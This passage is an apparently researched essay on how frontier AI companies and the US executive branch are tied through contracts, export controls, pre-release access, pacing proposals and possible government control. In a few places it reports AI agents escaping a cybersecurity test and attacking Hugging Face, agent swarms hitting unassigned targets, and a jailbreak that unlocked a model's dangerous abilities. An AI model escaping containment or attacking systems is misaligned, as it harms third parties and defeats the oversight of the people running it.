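# Close ties between frontier AI companies and the US executive branch

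## How AI companies and the US executive branch are connected

A few American companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and xAI, which Elon Musk has merged into his rocket company SpaceX, makes Grok. Meta, which owns Facebook, also trains its own models. People who work on AI policy call these the frontier AI companies. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips they use, sometimes joins them in their dealings with Washington.

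The executive branch is the president, the White House offices, and the departments and agencies under them, but not Congress or the courts. In 2023, the White House's main arrangement with frontier AI companies on AI safety was a set of voluntary promises. By the end of 2026, there were also military contracts, a scheme for giving the government models before their release, a presidential task force, and an export order that had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market for more than two weeks.

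There is now political debate over how close AI companies and the US executive branch should be. Closeness here means how much information, money, staff, influence and control pass between a company and the executive branch. These don't always increase or decrease together, so it helps to look at who deals with whom, and over what.

### Who in the government deals with the companies

No single agency is in charge of AI. In the White House, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, the president's science adviser, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, all have a say in how the government handles new models. In October 2026 President Trump added a temporary task force, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. It answers to Trump and Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence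 director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times) lists its three vice chairs: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and the director of the federal personnel office.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under agreements with the companies. The department also runs export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may go to foreign countries and foreign nationals. It can use these controls to make a company cut off its users.

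The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War) is mainly a customer. It includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The intelligence agencies' interest in AI predates the current administration. In October 2024, President Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security. According to *National Security Memorandum on AI*, a summary in the policy database AGORA, the memorandum called for partnerships and for recruiting AI talent, and applied mainly to the government itself.

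Trump gave the NSA a much more specific job in an executive order of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register (2026) carries as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models", on the basis of a classified benchmark. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer that takes part can:

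- ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The Commerce Department has only a consulting role under the executive order, which is a little odd, given that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR compared the signed text with a May draft and found that the drafters had since added the commerce secretary.

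The Justice Department prosecutes crimes, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive and anticompetitive business practices. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, so it is aimed more at criminal users than at AI companies. As for the companies, Clayton told the television channel CNBC in October that enforcement against any AI wrongdoing would go through the FTC or the Justice Department, as the broadcaster CNA reported in *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who can open investigations of AI companies, also heads the law enforcement committee of the task force that is in talks with them.

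### Six kinds of tie

AI companies and the US executive branch have at least six kinds of ties, each of which raises its own worries. People who argue about how close these ties are often misunderstand each other because one is thinking of contracts and another of campaign donations.

When people talk about cooperation on safety, they usually mean sharing information. In June 2026 Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity involving its models, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Outlook Business described in *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026).

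The most familiar connection is that the executive branch buys the companies' products. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, announced in December 2025, lets staff use Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok for research and paperwork.

The government also has a say in whether a company may release a model, and to whom. CNA reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners.

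People move between the AI industry and the government, sometimes more than once. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, served as Trump's AI adviser and then left the post. He is now an outside participant in the task force, and Clayton has said that he will lead its study of AI risks.

Political money connects AI companies to the executive branch less closely than it may seem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna put $50 million into the 2026 elections, mostly for Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). But 2026 was a midterm year, with no presidential race. Money for congressional and state candidates affects the executive branch only indirectly, through the gratitude of a president whose party it helps.

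Policy advice is the hardest tie to measure, as the June order shows. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners got it, and the signed order allows 30. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, quoted a consultant who attributed the delay in signing the draft to industry pushback, including from Sacks. When Trump called off the May signing, he told reporters that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China (Fortune, 2026). Both accounts could easily be true, since a company that wanted a shorter review would raise the same worry about China. However, BGR noted that some in the industry had pushed for 14 days, which they did not get.

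Anthropic is fairly close to the government on sharing information and getting permission for its models, but the two have been in court over purchasing. In late June 2026 Lutnick wrote that his department had "worked closely" with the company for two weeks to get one of its models approved. In those same weeks Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a danger to the military's supply chain after a dispute over limits on the use of Claude. *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (Geo News, 2026) covers both events. In September the company signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported in *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) that Public First, a political group that has money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million on the midterms to promote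 candidates who want stricter regulation. Trump has rejected such regulation.

OpenAI is a clearer example of close ties, though an imperfect one. It sells to the Pentagon, signed the Accord, and has a president who donates to Republicans. It also complied with the request about GPT-5.6, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained publicly as it did so: "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

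### What each side can do to the other

The mildest way the government can put pressure on an AI company is by offering or withdrawing contracts. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract in its dispute with the Pentagon. A supply chain risk designation is more severe, because it formally finds that a supplier endangers national security and excludes it from some or all government systems. The Pentagon tried this with Anthropic too, but a federal judge blocked it, so the courts place at least some limit on this power.

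Export controls proved stronger than most people had assumed. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. The order did not cover American customers, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the directive an escalation and advised developers to consider whether they need controls that check their users' nationality. A company that lacks these controls can hardly obey such an order without closing the model to everyone.

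Trump's order of 2 June states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Ten days later, his administration used a different power to stop the distribution of two models.

The government also has leverage over AI companies through Justice Department and FTC investigations and through permits. A large data centre needs a great deal of electricity, and new power plants and transmission lines often need federal approval, which officials can speed up or delay. Finally, secrecy gives the government leverage. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and under the June order officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a company could find out that its model has crossed the threshold without ever learning much about the test.

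The companies' influence over the government comes mainly from having the models. The June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence, including frontier models where appropriate, but the government has no frontier models of its own to provide. The companies also have the computing power to train and run these models. Google and Meta mostly use their own data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic largely rent computing power from other firms, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

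AI companies also have much of the expertise. Hadas Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported for CNN that the June ban began after Amazon said it had discovered a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that gave Fable the abilities of the more dangerous Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. The government had to act on this technical disagreement between two companies within days or weeks.

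Companies can refuse officials' requests, since the June framework and the White House Accord are both voluntary. But I'd be wary of reading too much into "voluntary" when the officials making the requests also control export rules and government contracts.

### Chronology

- **21 July 2023.** Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House.
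- **30 October 2023.** Biden signs an executive order on AI, which the Federal Register (2023) carries as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It includes testing and reporting duties for developers.
- **20 January 2025.** Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day back in office. The law firm Linklaters read the move as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation.
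- **23 July 2025.** The White House publishes its AI Action Plan. According to the law firm Skadden, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan treats export controls and national security screening as essential tools.
- **December 2025.** Trump signs an order on federal pre-emption of state AI laws, meaning that federal policy would override them. The law firm Lathrop GPM (2026) described the order of June 2026 as building on this one.
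- **26 March 2026.** A federal judge blocks the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.
- **2 June 2026.** Trump signs the order on early government access to frontier models, without a ceremony.
- **12 to 30 June 2026.** The export order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 takes effect, and the Commerce Department lifts it less than three weeks later.
- **29 September 2026.** Six companies sign the White House Accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."
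- **15 October 2026.** The Super Intelligence Force adopts its charter, which starts a 120-day clock that runs out in mid-February 2027. Ashley Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that it commissioned a study of AI risks at the same meeting. Members discussed no new laws or rules, by the White House account that NDTV carried in *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.
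- **3 November 2026.** Democrats win control of Congress in elections that, as Chow (2026) described in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, turned partly on anger about data centres. Industry leaders had been bracing for this a month earlier, according to Ashley Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, promises the technology companies a great many subpoenas.
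- **3 December 2026.** Officials meet SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to put dates on the Accord. The companies agree to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Observers hold three different views of how companies and government should deal with each other. Those who favour close cooperation think the two should share what they know early and often, because officials cannot manage a technology they see only from outside and companies cannot fend off hostile states alone. Those who favour government authority think decisions this important belong to public officials with the legal power to give orders, and some would even nationalise the companies. Those who favour distance think that unless dealings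 stay formal and public, companies will capture the agencies meant to oversee them and officials will pressure companies to do things no law requires.

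## The case for close cooperation

Advocates of close cooperation argue that a frontier AI company and the government each have part of the information needed to judge how dangerous an unreleased model is. The company knows what the model can do, while the government knows which foreign hackers might want it and runs or coordinates many of the defences they would meet.

### The information argument

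In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Clark (a co-founder of Anthropic) warned that governments lacked the detailed, timely information they needed to govern AI. They predicted that, if nothing changed, companies would release systems that surprised officials, and legislators would react with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking." They proposed that governments test commercial AI systems for bias and reliability, follow research benchmarks, and track how much computing power new results took.

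In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access to company secrets under this remedy, so officials would study only what an ordinary customer could get. Customer access no longer covers the models that worry people most. In April 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own) escaped from a cybersecurity test, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. An official with a customer's account could not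 have examined that model or Mythos.

The present-day argument for close cooperation goes further than Whittlestone and Clark's. Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into a certain make of industrial controller in three attempts out of ten. Its engineers don't know that a foreign intelligence service has been probing water utilities that use that controller, or that most of those utilities haven't installed the security fix. Officials know both facts but have never heard of the model. If the two don't share what they know, the company might release the model in good faith, and officials might restrict a harmless model while allowing this one.

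A company can ask its model how to build a nuclear weapon, but only someone with the right clearance can judge whether the answer would work. So the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, cites this as a working partnership and wants CAISI and the national laboratories to keep using classified data to test models for chemical and biological risks.

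The fullest recent statement of the case is *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025). Ben Buchanan was President Biden's special adviser on AI, and Tantum Collins worked on technology at the National Security Council. They proposed that the government supply what companies can't get by themselves, such as power for data centres, visas for foreign talent and protection from spies. In return, the companies would help officials understand AI and use it in national security. Their model is the American railways of the 1800s, which private firms mostly built, under public safety rules. They don't want the strict state control that governed nuclear weapons.

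Buchanan and Collins also argue that if a single user could one day cause a catastrophe with an AI model, or if AI took over a large share of human work, officials would have to make historic decisions very quickly about a technology they did not invent. They concede that close ties don't guarantee good decisions, but say such ties give Washington "a fighting chance." They also disclose that Buchanan advises AI companies, including Anthropic. This matters because Anthropic would be among the first to benefit from faster permits and free security advice.

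This argument has a weak point, and Buchanan and Collins supply part of the evidence for it. They report that many of the AI experts the Biden administration hired have since left the government or lost their jobs. CAISI does test models before release, but an early test result is of little use to an office with nobody who can interpret it. Officials would have to ask the company what the result meant, and the company would then be assessing its own model.

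### Spies and early warning

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the secrets companies most need to protect. A thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Foreign spies also want the algorithmic tricks that let companies do more with the same computing power. These would especially help China, which is short of advanced chips. Buchanan and Collins suspect that companies guard these tricks far less well than the government guarded its atomic secrets, because the government has had so little to do with them. They want agencies to pass on intelligence about hacking attempts, advise on security and help vet foreign recruits.

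The companies want this kind of help too. In March 2025 Anthropic recommended that the White House set up classified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies and speed up security clearances for people in the industry. But CSET notes that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it would expose the source. It also expects that protecting weights from a hostile state could take years, since the companies have to guard their models while large numbers of strangers use them.

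Vetting foreign staff could also backfire. Buchanan and Collins cite a study finding that 70 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States came from abroad, and they blame Trump's visa policies for driving such people away. The export order of June 2026 covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Officials may be more inclined to issue such orders if a company invites them to advise on its foreign staff, although a company that doesn't could still receive one.

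In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with frontier AI companies that included some unusual clauses meant to give it early warning of risks. The companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which meant predicting the problems their own future products might cause, so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, quotes the clauses from an article in The Intercept, along with objections from the institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI. Khlaaf sees a conflict of interest in letting companies report on the risks of what they sell, and a "subversion of democratic processes" in letting them settle questions of life and death. She prefers independent assessment, and doubts that companies whose models broke into other firms' networks during testing are fit to help design safeguards.

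Khlaaf is right that a supplier is a poor judge of its own products. It might play down a danger to avoid losing a sale, or exaggerate the power of its next model to win one. However, outside assessors can only test models that already exist. The companies' own research plans are probably the best evidence of what next year's models might do, so the Pentagon has good reason to ask about them. The companies' forecasts are useful if officials later check them against independent tests. But a purchase contract is an unreliable way to obtain them. When Anthropic lost its contract, the Pentagon presumably lost any forecasts the company still owed it.

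### Holding back together

Close cooperation might also help companies slow down when none wants to go first. Suppose two companies, each with a powerful new model, must decide at the same moment whether to launch it or hold it back for more safety work. If both hold, each gets 3 points. If both launch, each gets 1. A company that holds while its rival launches loses its customers and gets 0. Whether a company does better by holding when its rival holds depends on whether it would get more than 3 by launching alone.

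| A company's choice | Its payoff if the rival holds | Its payoff if the rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3 | 0 |
| Launch, where a lone launcher gets 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Launch, where a lone launcher gets 4 | 4 | 1 |

A lone launcher might get only 2 if it won customers but also took the blame for any accident. Each company then does better by doing whatever it expects its rival to do. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both companies want the same outcome, and only doubt about each other keeps them from it. If a company puts the chance that its rival will hold at *p*, then holding is worth 3*p* on average and launching is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding is better when *p* is above one half. An official who had seen both companies' models and plans might be able to raise each company's estimate above one half just by telling it what the other was doing.

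A lone launcher might instead get a payoff of 4, for example if being first brought a lasting lead. Launching would then beat holding by exactly 1 whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't help, because a company that is certain its rival will hold still gains by launching. A rule that lowers any launcher's payoff by more than 1 does help, provided that someone enforces it on both companies.

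The companies face this choice again with each new model, which weakens the result a little. Suppose each company threatens to launch in every later round if the other ever launches. Holding back brings 3 a round, while launching brings 4 once and 1 in every round after that. Holding back is then the better choice for any company that values each round at least a third as much as the one before it. But this only works if each company can see what the other is doing and if losing the next round still matters. Many people who want to slow AI down fear that the next round won't matter, because a company whose AI could build its own successors might gain a permanent lead.

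It is hard to say which of these games the companies are in. Axios calls their position a classic prisoner's dilemma. But OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack without waiting for its rivals, so holding back alone can't always be ruinous, at least for a short time. Information can also change the payoffs. If a company learns from an intelligence agency that criminals are waiting for its model, it may expect a lower payoff from launching alone, perhaps 2 instead of 4. This only works for damage the company would have to pay for, so the briefing wouldn't change the expected payoff if the victims were strangers who can't sue.

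### What the letter and the essay ask for

In late July 2026, employees of the frontier AI companies appealed to the government in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatures when the blogger thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" to pace automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. They wanted these tools to exist before they were needed, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

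OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development, so the letter was partly company policy. A little under half of the early signatures came from Anthropic. By one count, which used LinkedIn for staff numbers, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's. SpaceX was missing. Its absence matters a good deal in a scheme where one launcher can leave everyone else with 0, although Musk spoke in favor of pacing in September.

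Fortune noted that the government that received this request was already holding some models back, with few rules and little transparency. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thought the signers had asked for too little. He said security measures would be futile once AI systems were improving themselves in earnest, and he couldn't see how more oversight would solve the problem either. If he is right, officials and companies could share everything they know about such a system and still be unable to control it.

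Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could act together against targets nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Even an extra year or two, he argued, would let researchers greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, and the government has a part in each:

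- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The law makes some of this difficult, so they need government support.
- The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify them.

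Government support matters for the second step because of antitrust law. Holland & Knight explain that a court could treat a joint promise to slow development as an agreement to restrict output. If the court found that the promise's sole purpose was to restrict output, the promise would be illegal no matter how good the safety reasons were. An agreement to fund safety research together, while each company sets its own timetable, would look very different to a court. So even in the assurance game, where a simple promise would be enough, the companies can't make one without legal risk. In a footnote, Amodei suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions."

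Critics saw the appeal for an antitrust exemption as a request to form a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questioned how independent the evaluators would be. METR, the group Amodei named, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture, another evaluator, $1 billion over five years.

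The two-company game can't settle this dispute, because its payoffs cover only the companies. Each company might get 3 for holding back because its models cause fewer accidents, which also benefits the public, or because it no longer has to compete as hard, which leaves the public worse off. Someone other than the companies has to work out which it is.

Amodei has moved towards supporting binding law. In June he wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later, the government used export controls to stop two of Anthropic's deployments. In the September essay he called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, since it also covers those unwilling to cooperate. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei,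 2026), he was outlining legislation that included risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called in writing for regulation by mid-July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and OpenAI has its own blueprint for federal rules.

Binding rules would still require close cooperation, because someone has to check whether the companies comply. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes, among other options, that companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the shares. These shares are a cruder measure than a company's estimated risk of catastrophe, but they are the same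 for every company. The group warns that a more ambitious rule capping each company's estimated risk would give a government more room to punish a company it disliked.

### Would a disclosure law be enough?

The government could obtain much of this information by law, without being on good terms with the companies. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, proposes that, at a minimum, developers be required to report their models' capabilities, any incidents and their stocks of hardware, and that whistleblowers have legal protection. CSET goes further on public disclosure and wants companies to publish the document that defines how a model should behave, enough evidence for outsiders to judge how they manage risks, and who has access to the most powerful capabilities. A legal duty would apply to every company, including one that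 has quarrelled with the Pentagon.

Defenders of close ties reply that a law can't specify in advance what officials will need to ask. AI's short history supports them fairly well. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark listed facial recognition, faked video, biased software and recommendation systems that radicalise people as the pressing problems. A disclosure law built on that list would have given officials error rates by skin colour but no information about agents that trade messages on an unapproved board. Whittlestone and Clark did suggest watching for AI that attacks software on its own, but mainly in public research. *The Closing Window* favours mandatory reporting, yet concedes that the study of AI threats is still young and that standard tests often miss important capabilities.

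But legislators can give officials the right to ask questions instead of writing out the questions themselves. Some bank supervisors already work alongside a bank's employees, and Amodei cites them as a precedent for his evaluators. An inspector with a desk at an AI company and a legal right to see its records could follow up an odd test result the same afternoon. This contact would be very close, but it wouldn't depend on a contract or the company's goodwill.

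Disclosure wouldn't stop a race by itself, either, because in the prisoner's dilemma a company launches even when it knows everything about its rival's plans. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, wants more transparency at home as a first step, but he thinks only verifiable agreements between countries can deal with international competition.

A reporting duty also doesn't get information from the government to the companies. Anthropic could file flawless reports for years without learning which foreign service was trying to steal its model weights. CSET therefore recommends that the government and the companies regularly share threat intelligence with each other. It also suggests that a body such as CAISI receive the companies' most sensitive reports and pass them to an agency that can act on them. Some of these reports would have to stay secret for a while, because companies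 worry about their rivals and officials may want to keep adversaries uncertain. CSET has reservations about this secrecy, since too much of it would breed mistrust abroad and leave people outside the government unable to respond.

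## The case for government authority over the companies

Close cooperation leaves a company free to say no to the government, which people who favour government authority think is a mistake. They think an elected government should decide how to use a technology that could help win wars or monitor a whole population. The companies that build it can advise, but shouldn't make the final decision.

### The democratic mandate

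In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts adopt "any lawful use" terms, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. These terms, better known as "all lawful purposes", let the military use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved.

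Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, made the department's case in February. He argued that Congress writes the laws, the president signs them, agencies write the regulations, and the military complies, so a company that adds its own limits is making policy without being elected. "That is not democratic," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026).

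Michael wanted safeguards, but ones designed for military work. His examples in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI use* (2026) were a drone swarm that moves too fast for human reactions and a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to shoot it down. He told SecurityWeek that Anthropic offered exceptions for cases like these, but that he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Fortune (2026) reported that he also feared a safeguard or refusal might stop the software mid-operation and put troops at risk.

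*Who Governs the Machine?*, by Fried at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, turned these complaints into a general argument. It argues that words such as "weapon" and "offensive" are vague, and someone has to interpret them in a crisis. If each company has its own rules, an operation could comply with one supplier's policy and break another's. And once the military depends on a model, a company that can withdraw it has something close to a veto over the state.

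Much can depend on how Anthropic's own rules are interpreted. Its usage policy, as quoted by Breaking Defense, forbade tracking the location of anyone, including foreigners, without their consent. Read literally, the policy would protect an enemy commander, although Amodei said the company supported lawful foreign intelligence work. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, by freesystems, credits Amodei with thinking about these problems in public, but objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces its own principles and could rewrite them at any time.

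But a company's refusal to sell is a veto only if the buyer can't go elsewhere. Until early 2026, Claude was the only frontier model cleared for classified systems, so Anthropic's refusal mattered a great deal. By the end of February, OpenAI had also agreed to supply its models for classified work. With several willing sellers, a refusal causes delay and expense for the Pentagon but doesn't decide policy. A refusal could become a veto again if one company pulled far ahead of the rest, or if all of them refused the same thing.

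Michael also treats acts of Congress and Pentagon regulations as the same kind of rule. Congress passed the surveillance laws he mentioned, but the rules on autonomous weapons he cited are the Pentagon's own regulations. These bind the department less firmly than an act of Congress because it can rewrite them.

In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, technology analyst Ben Thompson accepts the democratic argument, but his main argument is about power. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson writes, no government will tolerate a private company that controls it and claims independence. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will either destroy the company or remove Amodei. Thompson admits that current models don't yet rival the US military.

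This prediction may well be right, but it doesn't justify government control. A dictatorship would have the same reason to crush an independent AI company. Only the democratic argument gives citizens a reason to welcome government control, and that argument depends on how well elected officials are held to account.

### From a contract to a takeover

Government authority could take several forms. The table sets them out in rough order, from the least control to the most.

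| Form of control | What the government would get | What the company would keep |
|---|---|---|
| "All lawful purposes" contract | Use of an existing model for anything legal | The choice whether to sell, and control of future models |
| Priority order | First place in the queue for an existing product | Its usual terms of sale, in most cases |
| Compulsory contract | A model on conditions the president sets, if the courts agree | Its ownership, managers and other customers |
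| Equity stake | A share of the profits, and perhaps votes | Most day-to-day decisions |
| Public-private partnership | The main say over the largest training runs | Profits, and a right to be consulted |
| Nationalisation | The models, the data centres and the power to appoint managers | Nothing, though its staff could still resign |

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence, including through priority orders and compulsory contracts. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), examines how far the law might reach.

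Agencies regularly use priority orders under the Defense Production Act, including for software, and few people dispute them. The reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 order rested on the act's milder power to gather information. The power to make a company accept a contract is much less certain, as is the related power to allocate goods and services, which the government has barely used since the Korean War.

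Companies can ordinarily reject orders for things they don't supply. If Hegseth had demanded Claude without the limits in Anthropic's contract, the dispute would have depended on whether that was a different product. The government could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms, since the act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells and that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude. Rozenshtein thinks that neither argument is certain to win but that the act's broad wording arguably favours the government.

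An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Such an order might also violate the First Amendment if the courts decided that training a model is a form of expression. A decade ago, a federal magistrate judge rejected the government's attempt to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, though the government relied on a weaker law then.

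The administration had apparently dropped the threat by 27 February, according to Lawfare. But a threat can be useful even if a court would strike down the order. A company that can't tell whether an order would be legal may prefer to negotiate, especially since disobeying one can be a crime.

The government can't use the act to seize a company, so a president who wanted to take over an AI company would need other legal authority. The act once let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

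Buying shares is easier. SMI's *DPA Reauthorization Bill Includes Limits on Equity Investments* (2026) reports that the administration obtained stakes in several companies in the year before June 2026, and that the Republican senator Roger Wicker observed that "little law currently exists" on the Pentagon's use of such investments. One of those companies was the chipmaker Intel. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts that in early June Trump also showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies.

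A government stake in an AI company would give the public part of the profits, but it would also make the government both owner and regulator of the same company. If the government owned part of Anthropic, another export order like the one in June would lower the value of the government's own shares.

The Cairo Review expects government control to grow in stages. Officials would first demand information, then a say over releases, and then priority access and secure facilities for some models. The companies would stay in private hands but work under security clearances and reporting requirements, much as weapons makers do. An outright takeover would raise difficult compensation and constitutional questions, so it would probably come only after a crisis, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a dangerous training run that officials discovered too late.

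### A joint project with allies

The most detailed plan for a public-private project predates the current administration. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that the United States and its democratic allies build frontier AI together with the companies. He compared the arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs and an American company led the work.

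The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a data centre in the United States and train one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, they would build a larger data centre for the next model, and so on. They would eventually absorb the remaining private projects, partly by having the best chips sold first, or only, to the partnership. The US government would make the final decisions. Allies and companies could object, and could leave if their objections were ignored.

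Belfield compared this plan with private development and with a purely national project on seven properties. He ranked it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a hostile race and resistance to misuse. It came second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate. The feasibility ranking matters more than the others because the plan can provide the other benefits only if it is carried out.

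Belfield concedes other drawbacks. A data centre for the largest training runs of 2030 might require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the F-35 fighter programme is notorious for going over budget. More partners would give spies more ways in. Protecting the work from hostile states could mean windowless rooms, bans on personal phones and questions about employees' finances, sex lives and drug habits. He expects such conditions to slow research and drive staff away. Secrecy could also stop people from checking one another's claims, as it did when Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union had more bombers and missiles than the United States.

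Belfield hopes that several partners would restrain one another. But if Washington has the final say, the allies' main protection is their threat to leave, which would weaken once they had paid for a data centre on American soil. According to Fried, a French government advisory council called the export order of June 2026 "the materialization of the kill switch." The order gave allies more reason to want a role in such a project, but it probably also made them warier of leaving the final decision to Washington.

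Belfield considers full nationalisation very unlikely. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, taking them without payment would provoke strong legal and political opposition, and for decades the government has had little practice running large industries.

### Does the law cover what AI can do?

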